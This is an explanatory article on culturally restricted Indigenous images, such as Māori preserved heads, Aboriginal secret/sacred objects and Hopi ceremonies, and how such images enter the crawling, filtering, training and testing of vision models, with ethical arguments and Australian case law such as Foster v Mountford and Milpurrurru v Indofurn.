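# Culturally restricted images in the training and testing of vision models

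## What culturally restricted images are and how vision models use images

A culturally restricted image is one that a community's own rules forbid some or all people from viewing, copying or using, whatever its copyright status. Its source community is the people that the image, or the thing it shows, comes from. Aboriginal Australian, Māori, Hopi and many other peoples have such rules, some for sacred objects and others for the faces of the dead. Vision models are programs that classify, describe or generate pictures. The rules now concern AI developers because these models learn from collections of up to billions of images, mostly taken from the public web.

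An early twentieth-century photograph illustrates the problem. It shows Horatio Gordon Robley, a retired British officer, with the preserved, tattooed Māori heads that he collected. The online record from Wellcome Collection, a museum and library in London, is titled *Horatio Robley, seated with his collection of severed heads of Maori people*. It carries a Public Domain Mark, so copyright law does not restrict the photograph's use. Wellcome Collection's governors agreed to return two such heads and a piece of skull after a request from Te Papa, New Zealand's national museum, according to Wellcome Collection's *Repatriation of Māori/Moriori ancestral human remains*. Wellcome Collection still shows the photograph online free of charge, with an advisory that the material may offend "the originating culture".

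The New Zealand Electronic Text Centre (2007), a digital library at Victoria University of Wellington, decided differently about similar pictures. It wanted to publish Robley's 1896 book on moko, the Māori art of tattooing, which contains photographs and drawings of the heads. It first consulted academics, librarians, tattoo artists and the users of two Māori message boards, and reported that opinions were widely split. Ngahuia Te Awekotuku, a professor at the University of Waikato, wanted the whole work online. Most members of the National Library's Māori advisory committee urged caution, and some Māori librarians held that only the families of the people depicted could decide. In a poll on one of the message boards, 28 of 65 voters chose full publication, 15 wanted some images held back, 4 wanted only the text online and 18 wanted nothing online, but the Centre doubted that the poll reflected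 the community.

In the end the Centre published everything except the images of heads and other human remains. It recognised the heads as tapu, meaning sacred and set apart, and judged that showing them without express permission from the descendants would be disrespectful. The book went online in January 2008 (Scoop, *Historical Māori moko collection features online*, 2008). By then Google Books had already put parts of modern editions on the web, including a drawing of one of the heads. One institution's decision to withhold images does not bind others, and a program that gathers images from the web will take them from any host that shows them.

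### The main kinds of restriction

The rules are strictest for secret or sacred material. The National Museum of Australia's *Australian Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander secret/sacred, sensitive and private material policy* (2022) describes this class as objects that the uninitiated and members of the opposite sex may not see and, in some cases, may not know about. The museum treats casts and reproductions as it treats originals. The South Australian Museum applies an object's restrictions to photographs and written descriptions of it, so a caption alone can break a rule. In Victoria, the Victorian Aboriginal Heritage Council's *Secret or Sacred Objects* lets Traditional Owners, the Aboriginal people with inherited responsibility for an area, decide which objects qualify.

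Much of this material left its communities long ago. Gibson, who counts recordings of song and ceremony as part of it, writes in *Aboriginal secret sacred objects* that anthropologists and museum collectors traded for it in Central Australia from the late nineteenth century to the middle of the twentieth. Its presence on a public website is therefore weak evidence that a community gave permission. The organisation Local Contexts supplies Traditional Knowledge (TK) Labels, tags through which a community states its rules for an item. Communities can use the template in *TK Secret / Sacred (TK SS)* to tell users that material already circulating openly "was never free, public, or available for everyone".

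Access to sacred material can also depend on gender and initiation. The Australian Museum's *First Nations Restricted Collections & Repatriation Policy* (2025) keeps men's and women's restricted material in separate stores and, where staffing allows, lets only male-identifying staff handle the men's material and only female-identifying staff handle the women's. The label texts reproduced in Oregon Digital's *Local Contexts Labels and Notices* also distinguish material for the men (or the women) of a community in general from material only for those whom the community has authorised or initiated. When a company pays people to look at images and label them, the same picture may therefore be permissible for one worker and forbidden to another.

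Other images become restricted only when someone dies. In some Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities, custom limits showing a dead person's photograph during mourning, as Media Diversity Australia's *Reporting on Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Peoples and Issues* (2020) explains. When the arts leader Rhoda Roberts AO, a Widjabul Wieybal woman from the Bundjalung nation, died in March 2026, the public broadcaster SBS had already obtained permission to use her name, voice and image. SBS's *Media Guidelines and Cultural Protocols* (2026) extended that permission to other media, asked them to show a content warning, and stressed that there is no single mourning protocol and that families and communities decide case by case. A dataset frozen last year does not reflect restrictions that have begun or ended since.

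Human remains and burial goods form a separate class, which covers more than an outsider might expect. The Australian Museum counts hair and blood samples, as well as casts of bodies, as ancestral remains. It classes objects that incorporate human remains as secret or sacred instead, because their makers meant them for ceremony. *Stewardship of Human Remains*, a set of guidelines from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, notes that many of its points can also apply to images of remains.

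Designs and knowledge may belong to a clan or a family. Under the template text of Local Contexts' *TK Clan* label, use and sharing depend on clan membership and relationships. People may wear such a design in public every day and still object when a stranger copies it. Rangi Kipa, a moko artist, advised the New Zealand Electronic Text Centre against putting Robley's book online, partly because he expected others to profit from the designs.

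Some images are acceptable only in a certain place or season, or for a certain use. Uluṟu-Kata Tjuṯa National Park compares the rock details at certain sites to sacred scripture for the Aṉangu, the traditional owners, and says that only specific people should view them, and only at the sites themselves. Wide shots from a distance are welcome, so whether a photograph of Uluṟu breaks the rule can depend on the angle and the zoom. A park spokeswoman told Mathieson (2025), in *Tourists claim they were threatened with fines for snapping images*, that visitors who post to private accounts need no permit, but that the park asks people to take down pictures of sensitive sites. DispatchLIVE (2020) reported that Google removed users' photographs of the summit, which had closed to climbers in 2019, from Street View in 2020 after the park authority objected.

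Visitors to Hopi villages in Arizona may be allowed to watch a ceremony, but the Hopi Cultural Preservation Office prohibits photography, sound recording, sketching and note-taking. Local Contexts' *TK Seasonal* label covers material that people traditionally hear or use only at a particular time of year.

### How these rules differ from copyright

Australian lawyers and arts bodies use the term Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property (ICIP) for Indigenous peoples' rights in their heritage, knowledge and cultural expressions. In its *Protocols for using First Nations Cultural and Intellectual Property in the Arts* (2019), the Australia Council for the Arts counts photographs and films made by outsiders as part of ICIP. According to the protocols, copyright protects an individual artist's work, but the wider heritage it draws on often has no legal protection.

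| | Copyright | A community's own rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the right | The photographer or artist, or whoever bought or inherited the right | The source community, or a clan, family or custodian within it |
| How long it lasts | A fixed term, in many countries the author's life plus 50 or 70 years | No fixed term; some rules are permanent, others last for a mourning period or a season |
| What it controls | Copying, publishing and adapting a particular work | Also who may look, where and when, and who may know or describe what the image shows |

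Copyright and cultural restrictions can conflict, because a visitor who photographs a ceremony against the hosts' wishes will normally own the copyright in the picture. They can also last for different lengths of time. Photographs of Hopi dances from about 1897 are still restricted by the archive that holds them, according to the New Mexico Archives Online listing *Hopi Dances (Restricted)*. Sometimes a contract makes copyright match the community's wishes. For the funeral of Rhoda Roberts, SBS set terms that gave her family the copyright in the footage and gave other broadcasters a 24-hour licence.

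### How developers build an image-text dataset

An image-text dataset is a collection of images, or of links to images, with a caption for each. Its makers start with web pages saved by a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page. Many use the saved pages that the non-profit Common Crawl publishes. A second program finds the images in each page's code and pairs each image's address with its alt text, the short description that site owners write for people who cannot see the image.

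Datasets usually leave out the rest of the page, so they would not include an advisory like the one beside the Robley photograph, or a TK Label, unless their makers had set out to collect it. Te Papa's *Copyright and terms of use* asks the public to use images of taonga, Māori cultural treasures, only for research, study, personal and educational purposes, but a crawler does not act on such a request. Museums have been slow to study this danger. Te Papa, for example, stated in *Official Information Act (OIA) Request* (2026), a reply to a member of the public, that it held no risk assessment specific to automated scraping for AI.

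Dataset makers then filter the pairs. Programs discard tiny pictures, duplicates and very short captions, and often try to catch nudity or violence. Many makers also check whether the caption matches the picture. An existing model turns the picture into a list of numbers u and the caption into a list v of the same length. The score is the cosine of the angle between them, u·v / (|u| |v|), which is near 1 when the two point in nearly the same direction. The makers of LAION-5B, an open dataset of more than five billion pairs, kept English pairs that scored at least 0.28. Human Rights Watch later found personal photographs of Australian children in the dataset. This kind of filter measures only how well the caption describes the picture, so a museum's photograph of a sacred object is more likely to pass if the museum has catalogued the object carefully and given it an exact caption.

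Dataset makers then distribute either the image files themselves, which gives every recipient a copy, or only links, as with LAION-5B, which each user follows to download the images from the original sites. If a museum deletes a picture from its site, later users cannot download it through the link, but anyone who downloaded it earlier still has a copy.

### Training and testing

Training means showing a model the images many times and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, after each batch to reduce its error. The kind of model determines both what counts as an error and what information can leak from the model after training.

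A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, such as "mask" or "basket", and training raises the probability it assigns to the correct label. It outputs a label or a score and cannot produce images, but its developers need example images to train it.

An image-describing model takes in a picture and writes text about it. During training, it predicts a caption word by word from the image and the earlier words. The model outputs only text, but that text could describe what an image of a restricted object shows, which matters where the restriction covers descriptions too.

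Image generators work in the other direction, from text to picture. Many are diffusion models. To train one, the developer adds random noise to an image and has the network estimate that noise from the noisy image and its caption. The error is the squared difference between the estimate and the added noise. To make a new picture, the trained network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's words. Generators carry the greatest risk of reproduction because they can imitate designs and sometimes output a memorised training image almost unchanged.

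A generator can also break a community's rules without copying any single image. SBS's *How will AI affect Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander culture?* describes a trial in which the firm of Terri Janke, a lawyer and authority on ICIP, asked Stable Diffusion for art of the Wiradjuri, an Aboriginal people of New South Wales. Janke objects that anyone can type such a request, and that the result has no connection to the people it is supposed to represent. Kasosi (2025), in *Indigenous Peoples and AI*, recounts that Kenya's State Department of Culture ran a campaign in 2024 with AI-generated pictures of men wearing a Maasai women's neck ornament. Kasosi, who is Maasai, blames training on unvetted data. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the pictures alone what the model was trained on. The training data may have included too few images of Maasai dress, or many with poor captions.

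To test a classifier or a describing model, evaluators run it on a benchmark, a fixed set of images with agreed answers, and count how often it is right. To test a generator, they write prompts and have human raters or other models judge the pictures. Evaluators often publish their test images so that others can repeat the work, which starts a new round of copying. The table shows where along this route an image is open to each kind of exposure.

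| Stage | Copying | Viewing by workers | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawling and pairing | The crawler saves the page and the image's address, sometimes the file | Rare | None yet |
| Filtering | The makers download the file to score it | Staff look at samples; paid annotators see images if they write or correct captions | None yet |
| Distribution | Each recipient or downloader makes a copy | Anyone who browses the dataset | Anyone with the dataset can republish the image |
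| Training | Training machines hold the file, often in cropped and resized versions | Rare | The model may now be able to imitate, describe or recreate it |
| Testing | The test set holds a copy; an outside company's model may receive another | Test writers and raters | A generator may produce a likeness during the test |

### Consent and Article 31

No one ordinarily asks the source community for permission at any of these stages. Indigenous organisations invoke the standard of free, prior and informed consent, which means agreement that people give without pressure, before the act, with full information and a real power to refuse. Each of these conditions is demanding when applied to dataset building. Developers would need to seek consent before a crawler copies the image, because a community that learns of a model after its release can only object. The community would need to know about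 the later stages, including who will look at the image and whether the finished model could imitate it. Developers would also need a way to leave the image out if the community refused.

Some communities already have their own approval procedures. The Hopi Cultural Preservation Office's *Protocol for Research, Publication and Recordings* requires any project that involves Hopi intellectual property to consult the tribe and obtain approval, through a permit or another agreement. Gio Lugo Miole and Jonghwi Park of the United Nations University, writing in a United Nations magazine (2026), call for consent at every stage of an AI system's life, from design to revision. They add that some knowledge should not be digitised at all, which would rule out including it in a dataset.

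Both the consent standard and the claim to control images draw on the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007. Article 31 gives Indigenous peoples the right to "maintain, control, protect and develop" their heritage and their traditional knowledge and expressions. The right extends to what their sciences, technologies and cultures produce, such as designs, oral traditions, and visual and performing arts. The article also gives them a right to the intellectual property in all of these. Its second paragraph requires states to take effective measures, together with Indigenous peoples, to recognise and protect the exercise of these rights.

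Article 31 does not mention photographs or datasets. Kasosi argues that a state or developer who uses generative AI to reproduce sacred imagery without consent violates the article, and the word "control" in it supports that reading. Advocates of Indigenous data sovereignty, the right of Indigenous peoples to govern data about them, their lands and their cultures, go further and claim authority over the data itself. The CARE Principles of 2019 turned that claim into guidance for those who hold the data. Article 31 also does not mention free, prior and informed consent, but other articles do. Article 11, for example, requires states to provide redress for cultural, intellectual, religious and spiritual property taken without such consent or in violation of a people's own laws, traditions and customs.

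## Whether outsiders are bound by a community's restrictions

A community's rules bind its members because they belong to it. A programmer abroad who finds a photograph of a Hopi ceremony online may not be Hopi or have made any promise about such images, so any duty to leave the photograph alone must come from something other than membership. Anthropologists, archivists and Indigenous writers have proposed several grounds for such a duty, each covering a different set of images.

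### Grounds for a duty

The plainest reason for outsiders to follow a community's restrictions is to avoid harm. If circulating an image injures people, and whoever circulates it could easily refrain, they should refrain, whatever they think of the belief behind the rule. The injury need not be supernatural. Armstrong (1998), in *Beyond Good Intentions*, recounts that most Hopi villages closed their katsina dances to non-Indians in 1992, after a Marvel comic revealed something that Hopi children should learn only at initiation. The University of Nebraska Press also dropped a scholarly book about a sacred route after Hopi elders objected to it because thieves were already taking objects from Hopi sites. These examples document the Hopi response better than the damage, but the villages used to welcome the visitors they shut out, which suggests that they considered the damage serious.

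Much of the harm happens inside the community. In *Can Culture Be Copyrighted?* (1998), the anthropologist Michael F. Brown, otherwise a sceptic about such restrictions, cites Elizabeth Brandt's research at Taos Pueblo in New Mexico. Brandt argued that the Pueblo keeps religious knowledge from outsiders mainly to stop it from getting back to members who have no right to it. Religious offices there depend on who knows what, so a public archive can weaken them even if no outsider misuses anything. Armstrong quotes the anthropologist Peter Whiteley, who found that some Hopi object to certain scholarly works because they are correct. An AI model's caption or likeness may therefore do more damage if it is more accurate.

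Wrongful acquisition is a separate ground for holding outsiders to a community's restrictions. It assumes that someone obtained the image by force, theft or deceit, and that people who knowingly profit from a wrong share the duty to put it right, as a buyer of stolen goods does. According to Armstrong, the missionary Heinrich Voth forced his way into a Hopi kiva, a ceremonial chamber, during a ritual in 1893, and George Wharton James sneaked into one to take photographs in 1897. Holman (1996), in *Photography as Social and Economic Exchange*, quotes the ethnographer Matilda Coxe Stevenson's own account of sketching altars and masks at Zuni Pueblo in 1879 without the people's knowledge. Applying this ground requires facts about how a particular picture was made, and nobody has recorded them for most images on the web.

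Other photographers had permission to be present, subject to conditions. The argument from confidence holds that a person who receives something on such conditions must keep to them, and that a third party who knows of a breach must not exploit it. Courts have sometimes enforced such duties. Holman's account of Zuni suggests a wider version of the argument. Individuals there hold religious knowledge on behalf of the community, so a man who let a visitor photograph a ritual for money may have sold something he had no right to sell. The duty weakens as copies pass to people who could not have known the conditions. It is therefore weak for the operator of a web crawler, who is far removed from the original exchange, unless a label or a letter from the community makes the conditions known.

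In a keynote address published by the National Museum of Australia, the Zuni farmer and museum director Jim Enote (2016) says that Zuni people do better to learn face to face, "within arm's reach", and doubts whether digital media suit them. He says that some Zuni traditions also guard women and girls from images that might disturb their balance. *Collaborations*, from the A:shiwi A:wan Museum and Heritage Center, which Enote directed, describes how Zuni religious leaders saw a 1923 silent film of a sacred ceremony when they visited the American Museum of Natural History in New York in 2012. The two museums agreed on a new version, for which the Zuni museum corrected the titles, added a Zuni voice-over and cut scenes that non-Zuni people should not see. Uninitiated Zuni should not see some of those scenes either, so the restriction reflects whom the community has prepared to carry the knowledge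 rather than any special hostility to outsiders.

A closely related argument is based on collective self-determination. If a people may run its own institutions, and running a religion includes deciding who learns what, then an outsider who publishes despite its refusal makes a decision that belongs to that people. The Māori technologist Amber Craig applies this argument to AI. Hill (2026) reports in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* that Craig regards information as a living treasure that has its own tapu and that people should look after rather than own. She compares today's data gathering to the surveys that preceded the taking of Māori land. The CARE Principles rest on a similar claim to authority.

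It is hard to say where that authority stops. In 1995 a group of Apache tribes claimed exclusive control over all images, text, stories, beliefs and ideas relating to the Apache, including those produced by non-Apache people. Brown observes that this claim would cover John Ford's film *Fort Apache*. A self-governing people does not normally have a right to control what foreigners say about it. The argument from self-government is strong for material that came from a people's own restricted institutions, but weak for outsiders' commentary or fiction.

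The last ground is respect. If other people hold something sacred, anyone has a reason not to violate it needlessly, especially when they would lose little by refraining. This applies even to people who don't share the belief or know the picture's history. Non-Indigenous communities have also wanted such restraint. Holman notes that around 1900 the Bavarian villagers who perform the Oberammergau Passion Play repeatedly turned down large sums from people who wanted to film it. Respect covers more images than any other ground, but a good enough purpose can outweigh it.

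### Objections and the best replies to them

Brown's main complaint concerns the public domain, the stock of works that anyone may use. Copyright gives authors a limited monopoly in exchange for their work eventually entering the public domain. American law, he writes, has few precedents for removing information from it at a third party's request. A museum that does so for one group will get similar requests from others, some of them hostile to Indigenous peoples. Brown still worries about ownership in his later book, *Who Owns Native Culture?* (2003), which documents how Indigenous peoples have tried to redefine heritage as property in courtrooms, museums and archives.

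Kimberly Christen, an anthropologist who built a digital archive with the Warumungu people of central Australia, gives the fullest answer in *Does Information Really Want to be Free?* (2012). She traces the slogan in her title to a 1984 conference, where the writer Stewart Brand said that information wants to be expensive, because it is valuable, and also free, because copying it keeps getting cheaper. Internet activists kept only the second half. They also like to quote the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1918 that ideas become as free as air, but only "after voluntary communication to others". Christen argues that much of the material in Western museums and archives was never voluntarily shared. Drawing on the historian of ideas Lewis Hyde, she adds that the old English-style commons worked because they strictly limited who could use them and how much.

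This seems right, but Christen's reply holds only where the facts support it. If a community chose to share an image with the world, Brandeis's condition is met and the objection regains its force.

Brown also thinks control is hopeless, because digital copies spread too fast to track down. The Zuni museum concedes that it cannot realistically stop people from distributing the 1923 film. But dataset makers are only being asked to decide what goes into their own collections, not to remove every copy from the internet.

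Free inquiry is a more serious concern. Secrecy shelters abuses of power, and Brown warns that broad rights over culture could stop historians and anthropologists from writing about religion or politics in any detail. Some research has already met resistance. Scherer says in *W.H. Boorne's Photos of the Medicine Lodge Ceremony* that a journal declined her study of some ceremonial photographs for fear of offending Native readers. Indigenous peoples have also used ethnographic records themselves, as evidence in land claims and to revive practices.

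Archives already close papers for decades when a donor asks, and scholarship survives. If a collector's heirs can have that power, the people the collector photographed arguably should have it too. Restrictions can also be partial. A librarian who testified to Canadian parliamentarians, in a transcript on openparliament.ca, supported open access and said that Indigenous communities love to share their knowledge, but noted that some of it has levels of access, such as family. A historian who needs to examine one photograph has a real claim based on free inquiry. A company that wants a few billion pictures for a commercial image generator has a much weaker one, because it is not trying to learn anything about the ceremony in the photograph.

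Members of a community can also disagree about a restriction, as in the Māori debate over Robley's book, which makes it unclear whose view an outsider should follow. A Hopi professor encouraged Armstrong to publish her thesis on Hopi songs, but an anonymous Hopi reviewer then objected to it. At Zuni, according to Holman, the governor and some priests accepted photography as a concession to the United States, while religious leaders rejected it.

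Part of the answer is that every self-governing group has internal disagreements, and outsiders usually respect the decision of whoever has authority over the matter. While the matter is unsettled, caution is sensible, because a developer can add an omitted image later, but copies and trained models are hard to recall. The drawback is that whoever wants the strictest rule always prevails by default. Enote himself says that some Zuni men and boys misuse taboos to belittle women. Outsiders therefore do better to follow a community's own procedure for deciding than to obey every individual who objects, and they should not use the rule to stop a member from sharing her own work.

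A related objection is that restrictions freeze a culture. In a 2008 discussion of the Warumungu archive on the technology forum Slashdot, a commenter who claimed to have worked with Aboriginal people called the archive's access rules paternalist and asked whether Aboriginal people were not allowed to dissent. Brown argues more carefully that cultures have no clear edges and change by borrowing, so treating one as a fixed thing with an owner misdescribes it. He repeats the anthropologist Philippe Descola's example that nobody thinks the Greek people own the syllogism and should collect fees from software companies.

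The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah criticizes the idea of cultural property in *Cosmopolitanism* (2006). He argues that great art matters to people everywhere, who can feel connected to it whether or not they share its makers' identity. He doubts that a modern nation owns whatever earlier people made on its territory, and he fears that ownership by cultures would bring the same strict control that media corporations already exercise. But he does not defend looting, and he accepts that a community has a good claim to the return of an object central to its religious life. His case is strongest for works that their makers meant people to see. A restricted ceremony was never meant for a general audience, so strangers who cannot watch it lose nothing that its performers had offered them.

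Christen's archive shows how rules can stay flexible instead of freezing. Each Warumungu user had a profile listing family, ties to particular country and standing in the community, and the software displayed only items whose tags matched the profile. In Mukurtu CMS, the free software that grew out of the archive, a community can rewrite its categories and rules at any time. Christen also notes that people who happily choose which friends see their social media posts grow suspicious when a community makes the same kind of choice. Flexible rules answer the worry about freezing when the community runs the system and keeps it current, but the answer works badly for a developer who asks once, records the response and applies it for a decade.

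### Two test cases

Many Muslims hold that nobody should depict the Prophet Muhammad. Others disagree, and Muslim painters in Persia and the Ottoman Empire depicted him in manuscripts. Such a picture breaks a religious rule, as does a photograph that an intruder took of a Hopi ceremony in the 1890s, but the arguments about whether outsiders are bound apply very differently to the two images.

| Ground | Depiction of the Prophet | Hopi ceremony photographed by an intruder |
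|---|---|---|
| Harm to members | In part: distress, or intimidation where the picture is meant to demean | Yes: distress, and exposure of knowledge to members not entitled to it |
| Wrongful acquisition | No: the painter took nothing from anyone | Yes |
| Breach of confidence | No | Only if the hosts had let the photographer in on terms |
| Collective self-determination | Hardly: no single body governs Islam, and the artist may be outside it or a dissenting member | Yes |
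| Respect for the sacred | Yes | Yes |

Both cases involve respect and some degree of harm. These give an artist, teacher or developer reason to avoid gratuitous display and to warn viewers, but they don't amount to a veto, since a religion with nearly two billion followers would then decide what everyone else may paint. Brown raised a related worry that if the law punished people for trivialising Aboriginal symbols, conservative Christians could demand the same protection against members of the Native American Church who use Christian imagery in their rites. That worry is sound when sacredness is the only ground for a restriction, but it doesn't apply to claims based on how someone obtained a picture.

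The confidence argument also supports claims that its defenders may not like. Brown describes how the Church of Scientology used copyright to pursue people who had put its secret texts online, on the ground that only properly prepared followers should read them. That sounds much like the case for Pueblo secrecy. But the church recruits members and charges them large fees for access, which gives the public an interest in scrutinising it. A duty of confidence can give way to such an interest, and a developer would struggle to name a comparable public interest in copying a Hopi ritual.

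Brown and Christen nearly agree about the intruder's photograph. Brown rejects condemning colonial records as a whole. He would judge each by the standards of its own time, asking whether the collector used deceit or undue pressure, whether he kept his promises, and whether lasting damage followed. If the violation was serious, Brown accepts that an archive may restrict the material to the affected group or to people that group authorises. Sneaking into a kiva with a camera fails that test by the standards of 1897 as well as today's. *Book Review and Chapter* (2003), on the news site Indianz.com, quotes a New York Times reviewer who says that, for everyday cases, Brown prefers informal norms of decency and respect to new legal powers.

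Some old photographs of ceremonies fall outside this category. Holman found no evidence that anyone coerced the Zuni into allowing ceremonial photography. Some Zuni posed for money, and the governor hoped to win favour in Washington. The case for restricting those pictures has to rest on the religious leaders' authority, on harm and on respect. Calling them stolen would be inaccurate and would leave the Zuni who bargained with photographers out of their own history.

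### Training on an image that nobody will view

Suppose a program downloads the intruder's photograph, a model trains on it, the company deletes the file, and the model never produces anything like it. Someone may still have a legitimate complaint, even though no human has looked at the picture.

Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, have been making this assumption for years. In *Modeling the Sacred* (2024), Hutchinson, a researcher at Google, found thousands of papers in the field that appear to use religious texts. Researchers who described the Bible mostly praised its size, convenience and many translations. Hutchinson distinguishes between judging the practice by its consequences for people and judging it by how developers obtained the material, including who consented. The second judgment does not depend on whether anyone reads the text.

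Training a model on images that no person views weakens the harm argument more than the others. If the model never produces a likeness or description of the restricted material, it can't reveal a secret to a child too early or help a thief find a shrine. However, developers can rarely promise this in advance, because they can find out what a model has memorised only by testing it, and the tests are incomplete. Harm can also occur without anyone viewing the images. Craig fears that technology companies will absorb Māori knowledge, take its value overseas and sell it back to Māori.

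The arguments from wrongful acquisition and self-determination still apply in full to a company that trains a model on an intruder's photograph. The company has copied and profited from the photograph, and has made a decision that belonged to the Hopi. It may answer that one photograph among billions contributes almost nothing to the model. That reduces the profit, and with it the wrong, but it equally weakens any excuse for using the photograph. The argument from confidence depends on what was originally promised. A promise to use pictures only for study rules out commercial training, but a promise not to show them to anyone might not.

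Hutchinson reports a case that shows how much a community's control over its material can depend on legal rights. The African research group Masakhane had trained translation models on JW300, a dataset of about 100,000 sentences in each of 300 languages, taken from magazines on the Jehovah's Witnesses' website. After lawyers advised in 2023 that this breached copyright, Masakhane asked the denomination for permission, and it refused. The Witnesses publish the magazines to attract readers, so secrecy was almost certainly not the reason, but they could still refuse a use in which nobody would read the text for its message. A Hopi village that wants the same control over a photograph of its own ceremony usually does not hold the copyright.

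Whether it is disrespectful to use an image that no one views depends on what the rule forbids. If a mourning family asks people not to look at a face, a file that no one opens may not trouble them. Navajo healers traditionally destroy dry paintings when the ritual ends, and Brown recounts that staff at Harvard's Peabody Museum worried that merely keeping an anthropologist's drawings of the paintings was disrespectful. A training file would raise the same problem even if no one opened it. The ban on depicting Muhammad applies to making the picture, so the religious objection is much stronger when a user asks an image generator for a new one than when a model trains on an old manuscript page.

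The hardest case is a protective use, such as a museum training a classifier on restricted photographs so that it can find and withdraw other copies. The harm argument supports this because fewer people would eventually see the images. Self-determination still requires the museum to ask the community first, and the community could reasonably refuse if its rule covers copying or keeping the images as well as looking at them.

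## What the law requires

To have a case in court, a source community needs a legally enforceable right, and a moral duty to leave an image alone does not create one. Copyright is relevant because building a collection of image files requires copying them, but communities rarely own the copyright in the pictures they most want to restrict.

### Why copyright often fails

The photographer's copyright has expired in Australia for every photograph taken before 1955, and in the United States for anything published before 1931. Most of the pictures that outsiders took of Hopi ceremonies in the 1890s are therefore free for anyone to copy, however the photographer got them. The Indigenous scholar Gregory Younging, quoted in IPIC's *Indigenous Knowledge and Canadian Intellectual Property Law*, compares this with colonisers taking Indigenous land after declaring it terra nullius (land belonging to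 no one). He argues that intellectual property law treated Indigenous knowledge as "Gnaritas Nullius" (nobody's knowledge), and it passed into the public domain.

Copyright also doesn't cover inherited designs, because it requires an author who put skill and labour into a particular work, and nobody can name the author of a design that a clan has handed down for generations. Stories passed on only by word of mouth often get no protection either, as Terri Janke notes in *Minding Culture* (2003), her case studies for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO).

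Copyright also does not cover style, so a picture does not infringe merely because it looks Wiradjuri to a stranger. The picture that Janke's firm got when it asked an image generator for Wiradjuri art would infringe only if it reproduced a substantial part of an identifiable work.

Even a valid copyright can work against the community, because its owner may license the work without asking anyone. *Copyright and other protections* (McIntyre and O'Dell, 2005) describes the 1991 Australian case *Yumbulul v Reserve Bank of Australia*. Mr Yumbulul had made a morning star pole, a funerary object, under his clan's authority. He licensed the reproduction rights to an agency, which let the Reserve Bank put the pole on a commemorative ten-dollar note. His community criticised him severely. He sued, saying he had not understood the licence, and lost. The judge did accept that he had been mistaken about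 its limits, and remarked that copyright law did not adequately recognise community claims.

Since December 2000 Australian authors have also had moral rights, which let them demand credit and object to derogatory treatment of their work. Only individuals hold these rights. The federal government announced a communal version in 2003, but it never became law.

### Secrets told in confidence: Foster v Mountford

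The first Australian case to get around these gaps did not rely on copyright. In 1940 Pitjantjatjara elders showed the anthropologist Charles Mountford sites and objects of deep religious significance, in confidence. In 1976 he published photographs, drawings and descriptions of them in *Nomads of the Australian Desert*. Members of the Pitjantjatjara Council asked the Northern Territory Supreme Court to stop the book, arguing that the material could seriously disrupt their society if women, children and uninitiated men saw it.

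In *Foster v Mountford*, Justice Muirhead granted an injunction against the book that applied only in the Northern Territory, but the publisher withdrew it everywhere. Antons (2009) calls the case the first Australian decision to take account of Aboriginal customary ideas of secrecy. The duty of confidence has no fixed term and can last as long as the information stays secret, whereas the copyright in Mountford's 1940 photographs has expired in Australia.

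Mountford had received the secrets himself, but a later case concerned pictures that had reached people who made no promise. After his death, more than a thousand of his lantern slides came up for auction in Melbourne, over a hundred of them showing secret ceremonies. Howie (1982), in *Pitjantjatjara Council Inc and Peter Nganingu v John Lowe and Lyn Bender*, records that the council sued the slides' owner and the auctioneer in the Supreme Court of Victoria. The judge ordered them to hand the religious slides to a court officer and not to sell or show them. Council representatives then inspected the slides and identified the secret ones, and final orders gave the council ownership of the secret slides on behalf of three peoples. Howie's note covers the orders but not the judge's reasons, so it is weak authority for any general rule, though it does show a court acting against people who had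 no dealings with the elders.

A claim against a dataset maker who scraped such a picture from a public page would be harder to win. The law firm Piper Alderman, in *Native Extracts v Plant Extracts*, lists what an Australian claimant must prove. The claimant has to identify the information specifically and show that it is "relatively secret", that the defendant received it in circumstances that created a duty of confidence, and that there was actual or threatened misuse.

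The legal duty of confidence can extend to strangers. *The Importance of Confidence*, a textbook chapter that lists sacred rituals among the subjects this law covers, says a claim can be brought against anyone who acquires information with notice that it is confidential. As with the moral duty of confidence, a crawler's operator would normally lack that notice until the community wrote to it. A TK Label beside the image might also give notice, if the operator's program collected the label or a member of staff saw it.

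The secrecy requirement is the bigger obstacle. *Confidential information and trade secrets* (Clarke, 2025) states that information in the public domain is not confidential, but adds that selling a product does not always destroy a trade secret about it. By analogy, a photograph on a little-visited museum page might still be secret enough, but one that has circulated on dozens of sites almost certainly would not be. The best claim would concern an obscure image that a dataset maker keeps distributing after a warning. The original scrape would be much harder to challenge in court.

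The community would also have to identify the images to the court without exposing them further. The procedure in the Melbourne case is a useful precedent, because the court took custody of the slides and the council's own people sorted them.

### Copied paintings: Milpurrurru v Indofurn

Copyright protects an image better when it is a recent painting by a known artist. In the early 1990s Indofurn, a company in Perth, imported carpets made in Vietnam that reproduced works by eight Aboriginal artists. Some of the carpets were direct copies and others were simplified versions. One source was a portfolio that Australia's national gallery had published to teach schools about Indigenous culture. A director of Indofurn saw the portfolio at the factory.

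Banduk Marika, one of the artists, had made a print of a place where her clan's creation ancestors travelled. Janke reports that Marika had allowed the image to be reproduced respectfully in a book, but that putting it on a carpet, which people walk on, went against the image's whole purpose. Under her people's law, an artist is responsible for misuse of such an image even if she didn't know about it. Marika feared that her family would think she had sold the image without telling them and would not let her use important images again.

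Indofurn at first disputed that paintings based on traditional designs could be original enough for copyright, but it had dropped the point by the end of the trial. Justice von Doussa found great skill and originality in the works. For one of the altered carpets, he also took into account that the copied part of the painting depicted a sacred men's story. He ordered the company to hand over its unsold carpets and pay about A$188,640, part of it for personal hurt and cultural harm. He made one collective award so that the artists could divide it according to their own practices, and they chose equal shares.

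The artists never received the full sum. Indofurn went into liquidation, its active director became bankrupt, and two other directors won an appeal against their A$43,222 share.

Much of this would help an artist whose painting was included in a dataset. Putting a painting on a public web page does not give others a licence to copy it, just as the gallery's publication of the portfolio for anyone to study gave Indofurn no licence. A dataset usually holds the whole picture, so there would be little dispute that the copy was substantial. Damages for cultural harm could matter a great deal, because the licence fee for a single training image might be tiny.

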